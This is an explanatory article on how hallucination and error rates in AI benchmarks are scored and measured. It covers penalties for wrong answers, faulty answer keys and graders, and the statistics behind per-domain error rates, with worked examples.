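Some newer tests are much stricter. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, built a benchmark in which agents read case files and produce legal documents. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one task, in which the agent reviews contracts for a fictional $458 million takeover and drafts a memo for the board. The agent must meet all 57 of the task's marking criteria to get any credit.

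Artificial Analysis' version, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, adds a check for false statements. A deliverable scores zero if it contains a material hallucination (one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point), however many criteria it meets. Three models judge each deliverable against the criteria, and the score is the average share of judges that pass every criterion. The table gives four results from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, as of early December 2026.

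| Model (maximum effort) | Score | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Muse Spark 1.3 passed more criteria than any other model in the top 15 but ranked tenth, probably in large part because of its many hallucinations.

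Hallucinations, however, explain very little of the leader's low score. They averaged 0.03 per task, so they voided at most about four of the 120 tasks. Astra for Law lost credit mostly by missing at least one criterion in a long list. The median task has 55 criteria, and if each had an independent 94.4% chance of passing, only about 4% of deliverables would pass them all. The 20.8% score therefore does not mean that 79% of the documents contained false statements.

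The rule also discourages guessing less than it seems to. Suppose the criteria require the date on which a contract expires, and the agent is only 30% sure of it. The agent scores zero whether it omits the date or gets it wrong, so guessing is still the best policy. The rule deters only unnecessary claims, which can lose credit but can't gain any. Artificial Analysis also publishes a near-pass rate that allows one or two missed criteria but no material hallucinations. Under that measure, an agent can still get credit if it omits a doubtful date, but not if it invents one.

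The check compares the deliverable with the case files, but Artificial Analysis excludes citations of case law and statutes from the check. This is a large gap for a legal test, because an invented precedent like those in *Mata v. Avianca* wouldn't trigger the score of zero.

### Who should set the penalty?

Setting any penalty means judging how much harm an error does, and that judgment can determine which model scores highest. The table shows the launch scores of four models on AA-Omniscience, recalculated from their rounded shares of right and wrong answers.

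| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39 | 0 | −78 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39 | −10 | −108 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 5 | −57 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | −6 | −50 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 tie for first with no penalty, Claude 4.1 Opus leads with a penalty of 1, and Claude 4.5 Haiku leads with a penalty of 3. The last column doesn't show how the models would score if the prompt had stated the higher penalty, because they might then have declined more questions.

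Kalai and colleagues accept that the right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating how many people an elevator can hold. They propose stating the penalty and testing at several levels, so the evaluator doesn't have to find one correct value. This makes the scoring fair to the model, but a buyer still has to decide which level suits their own work.

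Real users rarely state a penalty, and Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are more realistic for this reason. A model could follow stated thresholds well and still misjudge the stakes when a nurse asks about a dose. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) therefore tests products that answer from a company's documents without telling them the scoring rule. It sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 4 because it holds that such an assistant should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. Evaluators need tests with a stated penalty to measure whether a model can follow instructions about risk, and tests without one to measure what customers get.

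Penalties could also differ by domain, with a higher one for medicine than for film trivia, but stakes vary within a domain too. A wrong date for the discovery of insulin matters much less than a wrong dose. Different penalties would also make scores hard to compare, since a model could score lower in medicine only because errors there carry a larger penalty. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* adjusts for profession, with business questions from AA-Omniscience making up 25% of its Finance & Accounting Index, but the weights reflect how often a skill is needed in the job rather than how much damage a mistake would do.

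### Do models merely learn to decline?

A suitable penalty for wrong answers doesn't reward models for saying "I don't know" to every difficult question. With a penalty of 1, a model that declines a question it has an 80% chance of answering correctly gives up 0.6 points on average. Running the same test with no penalty also exposes a model that declines too much, because every abstention then scores zero. GPT-5-mini attempted nearly every question when told to guess, so it passed this check.

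A more serious concern is that training may not teach models to adjust to a stated threshold or penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that when Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models with the threshold in the prompt, the models' decisions still didn't depend on it. Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) found that a single model trained on many penalties responded only weakly to them, but separate models, each trained for one penalty, did well when penalties were high. Developers may therefore find it easier to train a fixed level of caution than one that adapts to the user.

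Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, wrong and declined provides no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1987, but check". A reader may find such a reply more useful than a refusal, but a grader has to count it as either an ordinary answer or an abstention.

### How far leaderboards have changed

Some developers and evaluators now penalize wrong answers or give credit for declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues cite a net score in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. MathArena's test of false mathematical claims gives two points out of three to a model that admits it can't find a proof.

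The main rankings have changed less. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks into one score, moved to version 5.0 in October 2026. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, but the index doesn't use the benchmark's net score. Instead, accuracy counts for 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all replies that weren't correct) counts for 5%, up from 4% in June.

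Half of the index comes from five benchmarks that give credit only for success, so an abstention scores the same as a failure. One of them, HLE-Diamond, is a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam. Models taking it are asked to state their confidence, but the index counts only whether their answers are right.

Splitting AA-Omniscience into two parts also has an odd effect. Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 79 of every 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines or partly answers the other 9. Its contribution to the index, out of 15 points, is

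10 × 0.79 + 5 × (1 − 12/21) = 10.04

If it correctly answered one of the questions it now declines, the contribution would become

10 × 0.80 + 5 × (1 − 12/20) = 10.00

If the model correctly answered one question it had declined, its index score would fall slightly, because the same 12 errors would be a larger share of its non-correct replies. At these figures, declining one more question is better than answering it at any level of confidence. For a model with 40 right answers, 30 wrong and 30 declined, answering raises the expected index score when confidence is above about 59%. Under the net score, the threshold would be 50% for both models.

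## Mistakes in answer keys and graders

Every scoring rule relies on the grader's marks. If the grader marks a correct answer wrong, the rule penalizes the model for an error it didn't make. A measured error rate therefore reflects both the model's errors and mistakes in the answer key or grading, in proportions that differ between domains.

Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems, includes a question about the perimeter of "the figure shown", but the figure is missing. GPT-5 asked for the figure. The answer key gives 23, so the grader recorded an error. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) found 61 problems in the set whose original contest versions included an image, and most of those images were missing.

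### Audits of answer keys

MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of its questions contain errors, but the rate varies greatly by subject. In virology, 57% of the questions that reviewers checked had some fault, and 33% had a wrong answer in the key, so even a model that knew virology perfectly would have been marked wrong on about a third of them.

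Reviewers make mistakes too. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) rechecked 100 high school math questions that the same reviewers had checked and agreed with them on 99. In the remaining question, an expert had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many fields, has had several rounds of correction. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* describes a bug bounty, after which the company removed every error that the public had correctly flagged and finalized the set at 2,500 questions in April 2025. But many errors remained. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research organization FutureHouse found incorrect or misleading answers to about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions. The exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on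 each question and didn't have to check it fully.

In the most thorough audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the other 689. These counts exaggerate the effect on scores because some revisions changed only the worked solution, which graders ignore. The models' results give a better estimate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed and by 10 points across all the text-only questions, so the changed questions must make up about 26% (10/38) of the text-only set. Most other models' results imply a similar share.

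The type of fault depends on the subject. Among the questions that failed the first check, 37% in math and 38% in biology and medicine definitely had a wrong answer in the key. For roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of those in physics, engineering and the humanities, reviewers couldn't decide whether the answer was right. A corrected benchmark may therefore still be much less reliable in some subjects than in others.

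Wrong keys also make models look overconfident, because a model that is right and sure of its answer is marked as confidently wrong. After the revisions, GPT-5.2's calibration error on the changed questions fell from 63 to 28 on a scale where zero is best.

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, which created the exam, have since released HLE-Diamond, a cleaned set of 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis warns that its scores on this set aren't comparable with its scores on the full exam, partly because the new set includes 272 questions with images. The difference between a model's two scores therefore can't show how many of the old answers were wrong.

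### Why hard benchmarks have more faulty questions

Suppose an evaluator writes 1,000 questions and records the wrong answer for 20 of them (2%). Models answer 90% of the other 980 correctly, so the evaluator keeps only the questions that models are marked wrong on. That leaves 98 questions with correct answers in the key and, if no model happens to give the same wrong answers as the key, all 20 with wrong ones. Filtering has raised the share of faulty questions from 2% to 17%.

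The published error rate of an answer key includes only the errors found so far, so an early estimate can be far too low. After a second review of a random sample from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math problems, the research group that runs it, Epoch AI, estimated that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June update addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Expert reviewers had apparently missed most of these errors the first time.

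An audit can also overstate how many answer keys are wrong. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of questions about long documents, drew its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on. Wrong keys are overrepresented in such a sample, so the sample's error rate doesn't apply to the whole test. This method also misses wrong keys that match the system's answer, so the corrections mostly raise scores.

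### Tests that reject working code

Programming benchmarks often use automatic tests instead of an answer key. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real software projects. In each task, the model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests are then run to check whether the change works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details that the task didn't require. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, as in one task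 that describes a single bug but has tests covering three.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and the other 362 tasks may also contain faults. The best models were failing about 19% of all tasks at the time, so faulty tests could account for most of their failures.

They probably don't account for quite that many, because models can pass a faulty test if they have seen the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

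OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. A review by AI agents, in which a researcher made the final judgment, put the figure at 27.4%, and experienced engineers put it at 34.1%. The most common problem the engineers found was tests that check too little, which affected 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Such tests accept incomplete fixes, which makes the measured error rate too low.

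### Ranking models with a faulty key

Answer keys for short factual questions contain fewer mistakes, but the best models now make so few errors on these questions that even a few faulty ones matter. *HalluHard* cites an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, and an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web search. Faulty questions could therefore account for more than half of the 4.9% that the model did not answer correctly.

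Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 30 of them. Two models answer every question.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on the 970 sound questions | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong answers on the 30 faulty questions, all matching the key | 0 | 15 |
| True error rate | 1% | 2% |
| Right answers marked wrong | 30 | 15 |
| Measured error rate | 4% | 2% |

Model B makes twice as many errors but appears to make half as many. This can happen if the key's author and Model B both relied on the same mistaken web page. A model that got everything right would have a measured error rate of 3% and also rank below Model B.

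Faulty questions can change the ranking of models unless they affect every model's score equally, which nobody can assume. If 3% of the answer key is wrong, one model's measured error rate can be up to three percentage points too high and another's up to three points too low, which would shift the gap between them by up to six points. Even three points is more than the whole error rate of a model that gets 2% of questions wrong, so the test can't reliably rank such models.

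### Graders that favor some models

Even with a perfect key, the grader has to recognize a correct answer written in a different form from the key's. Ballon and colleagues removed problems with missing images and other defects from Omni-MATH, then had both Omni-Judge, the benchmark's original grader, and GPT-5 mini grade the same answers to the remaining 4,181 problems.

The choice of grader changed which model came first. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 12.0 points lower than GPT-5 mini did but scored Kimi K2 Thinking 3.9 points higher, so switching graders changed the gap between the two models by almost 16 points. The difference between the graders' scores also varied by field. For DeepSeek v3.2, Omni-Judge's score was 11.7 points lower than GPT-5 mini's in calculus and 2.8 points lower in geometry.

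Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the graders disagreed about GPT-5's answers. In 14 of these, the problem or its answer key contained an error. In the rest, Ballon and colleagues found that Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it treated equivalent expressions as different. It rejected one fraction that differed from the key only in how far it was simplified. This comparison can't reveal mistakes that both graders made.

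Using a better grader doesn't prevent errors caused by a wrong answer key. For example, one problem asks for all pairs of positive integers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists only four pairs, none with a number above 3, but 9 and 2 also work, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a complete answer, and the grader, GPT-5 mini, marked it wrong because it was instructed to treat the key as correct.

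A grader may also prefer answers from its own model family. Artificial Analysis uses panels of three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in some of its tests to reduce this bias. In AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects, only one of the three models decides each verdict, and the verdicts are split evenly among them. This limits any one company's influence on the total score, but it doesn't catch individual grading mistakes, as a majority vote might.

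The grader's instructions can matter as much as the choice of grader model. For AA-Briefcase's pass-or-fail criteria, the grader doesn't receive the files that the agent cites, so it has to judge citations by whether they are present, specific and well formed. An invented citation that looks right would therefore pass, even with a more capable grader given the same instructions.

### How closely HalluHard's grader matches people

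*HalluHard* checked its grader by having two postgraduate students label claims from ten responses to research questions. The work took about ten hours because they had to read the papers first. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the labels the students settled on together, and how often the students had agreed with each other beforehand.

| Comparison | Whether the source exists and matches | Whether it supports the claim |
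|---|---|---|
| The two students | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| *HalluHard*'s grader and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three automatic graders did well at finding sources and worse at judging their contents. SAFE, the checking program from LongFact, had the lowest agreement on both. It reads only the short extracts a search engine returns, so it can reject a true claim whose evidence is elsewhere on the page.

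The sample has only about 120 claims, so the 3-point lead of *HalluHard*'s grader over the OpenAI model on contents comes from about four claims. The sample also covers only one of the four domains, and a grader that is accurate on research papers may be less accurate on court judgments.

The agreement rate also doesn't show what kind of mistakes the grader makes. Suppose 75% of the claims are false. A grader that catches 84% of them and never flags a true claim agrees with people 88% of the time. A grader that catches every false claim but flags 48% of the true ones also agrees with people 88% of the time. The first grader would give an error rate of 63%, and the second 87%.

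### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

To correct an error rate, an evaluator needs two numbers in place of one. Let *s* be the share of false claims that the grader catches, and *f* the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. If the true error rate is *r*, the grader will flag

observed rate = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

Solving for *r* gives

true rate = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

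The table uses a grader with *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.08.

| Observed rate | True rate | Share of flagged claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 5% |
| 30% | 27% | 20% |
| 10% | 2% | 78% |

At an observed error rate of 60%, the false claims the grader misses slightly outnumber the true claims it wrongly flags, so the correction raises the rate. At 10%, most of the claims it flags are true. An observed rate of 5% would give a negative corrected rate, which is impossible. That would mean that chance had distorted the count or that the grader wrongly flags fewer than 8% of true claims in that domain.

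Low rates are also the most sensitive to a mistake in *f*. If *f* is 0.06 instead of 0.09, an observed 30% corrects to 29% instead of 26%, but an observed 10% corrects to 4.8% instead of 1.2%. *HalluHard*'s check is too small to measure *f* that precisely. If only a quarter of its 120 claims were true, the estimate of *f* would come from 30 claims, and one wrong flag would move it by more than three percentage points.

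The same formula can roughly correct for a faulty answer key. If a model's right answers to SimpleQA's faulty questions are always marked wrong, *f* is about 0.03. If the grader makes no other mistakes, the correction lowers GPT-5-thinking's shortfall with search from 4.9% to 2.0%.

The correction assumes that the grader treats every model alike, but Omni-Judge didn't. It also assumes that the human labels are correct, but *HalluHard*'s two student labelers disagreed about whether a source supported the claim in 7.5% of cases.

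Evaluators also can't reuse values of *s* and *f* measured in another domain. Suppose a model's true error rate is 5% in both law and medicine, and the grader catches 90% of false claims in each, but it wrongly flags 2% of true claims in law and 8% in medicine. The observed error rates will be 6.4% and 12.1%, so the model will look almost twice as unreliable in medicine. If the true rate were 50% in both, the observed rates would be 46% and 49%. Measuring *s* and *f* separately in each domain therefore matters more for comparisons between domains as models improve.

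## Dividing a benchmark by domain and measuring each part

An evaluator who wants separate error rates for law and medicine has to decide which questions belong in each group and how many each group needs. Dividing the benchmark into more groups shows more precisely where a model errs, but it also bases each error rate on fewer questions.

### Choosing the divisions

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted questions from 54 benchmarks by subject, skill, answer format and other features, and tested 15 open models on a sample of them. Among pairs of models whose overall accuracies were within 5 points, the typical gap was 1.2 points overall but 4.7 points within a subject. In 31 of the 105 pairs of models, the model that did better on science did worse on "art and sports". Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since two equally good models will often change order from one set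 of questions to another.

The most obvious way to divide a test is by subject, but error rates by subject can mislead on their own. Suppose a model errs on 40% of recall questions and 10% of questions it can work out, whatever the subject. If 70% of the law questions and 30% of the software questions test recall, its error rate will be 31% in law and 19% in software. The model is no worse at law, but its error rate is higher there because the evaluator made recall questions a larger share of the law section.

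| Division | Possible groups | Reason to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Law, medicine, software | Most buyers work in one field |
| Task type | Recall, derivation, long answer, unanswerable question | Each type produces different errors and needs different marking |
| Rarity of the fact | Papers with under 50, 50 to 500, and over 500 citations | Models err more on facts that few texts mention |
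| Number of steps | 1, 2 to 10, 11 to 100 | Errors accumulate over a long task |

Outsiders rarely know how often a fact appears in a model's training data, so evaluators need to estimate its rarity from a substitute such as citation counts. Dividing a test by both subject and rarity would help evaluators tell whether some subjects are harder in themselves or just contain more rare facts.

Question writers judge difficulty poorly, which makes it an unreliable fifth way to divide a benchmark. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency, analyzed 22 models' results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, so a low chemistry score on this test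 may partly reflect which questions the writers chose.

Dividing a benchmark by domain requires labeling each question, because the benchmark's name can be a poor guide to its contents. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* found that 65% of the English questions it examined fell outside the subjects their benchmarks advertised. More than half of the questions in the English exam MMLU concern the humanities and social sciences, while 76% of those in its Korean counterpart concern science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Comparing a model's scores on the two exams therefore partly compares its performance in different subjects. Automatic labeling also introduces errors, as the program that assigned subjects was right 87% of the time.

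Broad task types can also combine several skills. Kelly and colleagues began with five areas, such as logical reasoning and visual perception, but found in a pilot of 500 prompts that many mixed several skills. They switched to 23 narrower categories, each meant to test one skill, so that a failure would show which skill was missing.

Using every division at once would leave too few questions in each group for a reliable error rate. Six subjects, four task types, three levels of rarity and three lengths make 216 combinations, so 6,000 questions would give each about 28. It is more practical to report each division separately, using the same mix of task types, rarity and length in every subject so that the subject rates are comparable.

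### Fixing the divisions in advance

An evaluator who has already seen the results can nearly always find a grouping that favors one model. If a company's model does badly on tax law but well on contracts, moving the tax questions from "law" to "business" will raise its law score. This can happen unintentionally, because a grouping that produces a clear pattern looks more sensible than one that doesn't.

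*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define in advance what a test will measure and to measure each component of that separately. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. Evaluators can still look for unexpected patterns after the test, but should check them on new questions before treating them as findings.

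Results from small groups deserve particular suspicion because they are the most likely to be extreme by chance. *FormInv* (2026) compared models on math problems reworded in different ways and found that the models' ranking changed with the type of rewording. The most extreme reversals involved the two smallest groups, with 24 and 26 items, so the study treats those reversals cautiously.

### How precise is one domain's rate?

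If a model errs on a share *r* of *n* independent questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the standard error beside every score. The standard error is this formula without the 1.96. The margin is widest at a rate of 50%. The table gives the margin for AA-Omniscience, the recall test described earlier, and for the 10% of its questions that are public.

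| Set | Average questions per group | Margin at a 50% rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 6,000 questions, 6 domains | 1,000 | ±3 points |
| All 6,000 questions, 42 topics | 143 | ±8 points |
| 600 public questions, 6 domains | 100 | ±10 points |
| 600 public questions, 42 topics | 14 | ±26 points |

Jackson and colleagues chose the public questions so that models' overall results would closely match those on the full set, but they warn that results by domain or topic from the public set aren't reliable. The margins of error support this warning. For example, if a model gets 7 of 14 public questions on a topic wrong, its true error rate on that topic could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%.

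The *n* that determines the margin of error is the denominator of the published rate, which may be much smaller than the number of questions. At the test's launch, the model that attempted the fewest questions attempted 42% of them, or about 60 per topic. The margin for the share of its attempts that were wrong in one topic is therefore up to 13 points, rather than the 8 points that would apply if it had attempted every question.

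These margins are calculated by treating the questions as a sample from a larger population of similar ones. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on all questions like them). Benchmark accuracy has a smaller margin because it varies only when the model's answers change from run to run. A buyer almost always cares more about generalized accuracy, since its staff won't be asking the benchmark's questions.

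Running the same questions again narrows the margin of error less than adding new ones. Miller considers a test whose questions range evenly from those a model never gets right to those it always does. On such a test, a second run cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and more runs can cut it by at most two-thirds. For a topic with 143 questions, two runs would reduce the margin from 8 points to 7, and unlimited runs would reduce it to about 5. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. The margin doesn't include the grader's mistakes, which need a separate correction.

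### Rates close to zero

The usual formula is unreliable when a model makes very few errors. If it makes none in 20 questions, both *r* and the margin are 0, which would mean that the model is certain never to err.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Resampling the results, a common alternative, also performed poorly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which with *z* = 1.96 is

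[*r* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 errors in 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 0 errors in 143 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 2.6% |
| 1 error in 143 | −0.7% to 2.1% | 0.1% to 3.9% |

By this method, a model must answer about 380 questions in a domain without error before an evaluator can put the upper limit on its error rate at 1%. Many specialized tests are far smaller. FrontierMath had around 300 problems in 23 categories when Bowyer and colleagues described it, and some categories had fewer than three problems.

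### Questions that aren't independent

Ten questions about the same court judgment tell an evaluator less than ten questions about ten judgments, because a model that misunderstands the judgment may get all ten wrong. If each group has *m* questions, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between results on questions from the same group. At ρ = 0 the grouping makes no difference, and at ρ = 1 each group provides only as much information as one question.

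Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test's 9,622 questions gave the precision of only about 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by 10%.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) used a math test that generates many variants of each problem from a template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates.

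*HalluHard*'s claims are also grouped, with up to 15 from each of the 100 conversations in a domain. If the claims were independent, the margin at a 50% rate would be 2.5 points. If ρ were 0.2, the design effect would be 3.8 and the margin would be 4.9 points.

Corrections for grouping need a reasonable number of groups. Kelly and colleagues' category for causal reasoning has eight prompts from only two families, which is too few to estimate how much families vary. Qiu corrected 95% intervals by resampling whole groups. With ten math templates, the corrected intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. On coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, they contained it 53% of the time with two software projects and 0% with one. Taking ρ from earlier results instead raised this coverage rate to at least 93% for single attempts. Where possible, though, an evaluator should avoid the problem by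 drawing a domain's questions from many sources.

A high ρ doesn't prove that shared content causes the correlation. Among coding systems on SWE-bench Verified, the typical ρ within a software project fell from 0.034 to 0.012 once Qiu adjusted for task difficulty. Much of the apparent difference between projects came from how hard their tasks were.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

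Suppose models A and B answer the same 143 questions on a topic. A gets 60 wrong (42%) and B gets 46 wrong (32%). If we treat these as separate samples, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

That calculation ignores how the two models did on each question. Say they both fail the same 40 questions, A alone fails 20, and B alone fails 6. The 40 shared failures can't help to show which model is better, and neither can the questions both got right. The standard error of the difference depends on *b* and *c*, the numbers of questions that only one model failed:

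√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

With 20 and 6, the margin falls to 7 points, so the 10-point difference is larger than chance would usually produce. Miller recommends this paired comparison whenever two models take the same test, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models and pairing requires no extra testing.

Pairing two models' results is harder for some error rates. When the rate is the share of attempted questions a model got wrong, it covers different questions for each model, and restricting the comparison to questions both attempted may leave only the easy ones. When errors are counted by claim in long answers, the two models' answers may have no claims in common, so an evaluator has to pair the answers by prompt.

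Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d*, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an evaluator needs about

*n* = 7.85 × *v*/*d*²

where *v* is the variance of the difference between two models' scores on a question. Miller's example has *v* = 1/9 and a difference of 3 points, which requires 969 questions. In the example with 143 questions, *v* is 0.17, and the requirement rises to about 1,500. Even on Miller's more favorable figure, separate tests of 42 topics would need about 41,000 questions.

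### Many comparisons at once

If two equally reliable models take a test with 42 topics, and the evaluator compares them on each topic at the 5% level, about two topics will show a statistically significant difference by chance. If the topics are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^42, or 88%.

The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of comparisons, so each topic's *p*-value (the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good) would have to be at most 0.12%. This prevents most false alarms but misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of reported differences that are false. The evaluator sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, and the *k*th of *m* passes if it is at most 0.05 × *k*/*m*. Every result up to the last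 one that passes counts as a difference, even if some earlier ones did not pass.

| Domain | *p*-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Counts as a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.004 | 0.008 | Yes |
| Health | 0.012 | 0.017 | Yes |
| Software | 0.021 | 0.025 | Yes |
| Business | 0.040 | 0.033 | No |
| Humanities | 0.200 | 0.042 | No |
| Science | 0.600 | 0.050 | No |

Without a correction, business would count as well. Under Bonferroni, only law would.

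Real reversals can survive this test. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026), a study of AI graders in eight languages, found that 7 of 15 pairs of models ranked in a different order depending on the language, and all seven reversals remained significant after the correction. In one pair, GPT-4o led GPT-5.4 by 36 points in English but trailed it by 11 in Spanish.

### Steadier estimates for small topics

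An evaluator who can't afford more questions can borrow information from related topics. A hierarchical model assumes that the topics in a domain vary around a common average, and it pulls each topic's rate towards that average. The fewer questions a topic has, the stronger the pull. In a simple version,

estimate = *k* × topic rate + (1 − *k*) × domain rate

*k* = *T* / (*T* + *S*)

where *T* is the variance of true rates between topics and *S* is the topic's sampling variance, about 0.25/*n* at rates near 50%.

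Suppose a domain's error rate is 50% and its topics' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. A model gets 10 of 14 questions on one topic wrong, or 71%. Here *k* is 0.36, so the estimate is 58%, with a margin of error of about 16 points, compared with 26 for the raw rate. If the 71% came from 143 questions, *k* would be 0.85 and the estimate would be 68%.

The same kind of pooling works across the questions in a test. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), it gives steadier estimates of a model's performance on a task, particularly when the model has attempted some questions more times than others. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) combines the measured rate with a prediction based on the text of the questions and the model's confidence. NIST found that a hierarchical model usually gave narrower intervals than simple averages, though it relies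 on more assumptions.

One of those assumptions is that the pooled topics belong together. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pools subdomains such as Python and C++ but keeps coding separate from law. That is sensible, because a model's success at Python is some evidence that it will succeed at C++ but very little evidence that it will succeed with contracts.

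Pooling can also hide a high error rate on the topic that matters most. If a model errs on 71% of drug-dosing questions and far fewer of the other medical questions, a pooled estimate of 58% for drug dosing makes it look safer than the direct evidence suggests. Publishing the unpooled rate and the number of questions beside the estimate lets a hospital see the higher error rate.

### When the better model looks worse overall

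Suppose a test has 100 law questions and 100 software questions. Model A attempts 80 law questions and 20 software questions, and model B does the reverse.

| | Law | Software | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong share of attempts | 32/80 = 40% | 1/20 = 5% | 33/100 = 33% |
| B, wrong share of attempts | 10/20 = 50% | 8/80 = 10% | 18/100 = 18% |
| A, wrong share of all questions | 32/100 = 32% | 1/100 = 1% | 33/200 = 16.5% |
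| B, wrong share of all questions | 10/100 = 10% | 8/100 = 8% | 18/200 = 9% |

A gets a smaller share of its attempts wrong in both subjects, yet its pooled error rate is almost twice B's. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern reverses or disappears when the data are split into groups. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) illustrates it with invented trials of a drug that seems to help patients overall but harms them in every age group.

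The reversal happens because each model's pooled rate is weighted by its own mix of attempts. A's rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5%, and B's is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%. A looks worse because most of its attempts are in law, where both models err more.

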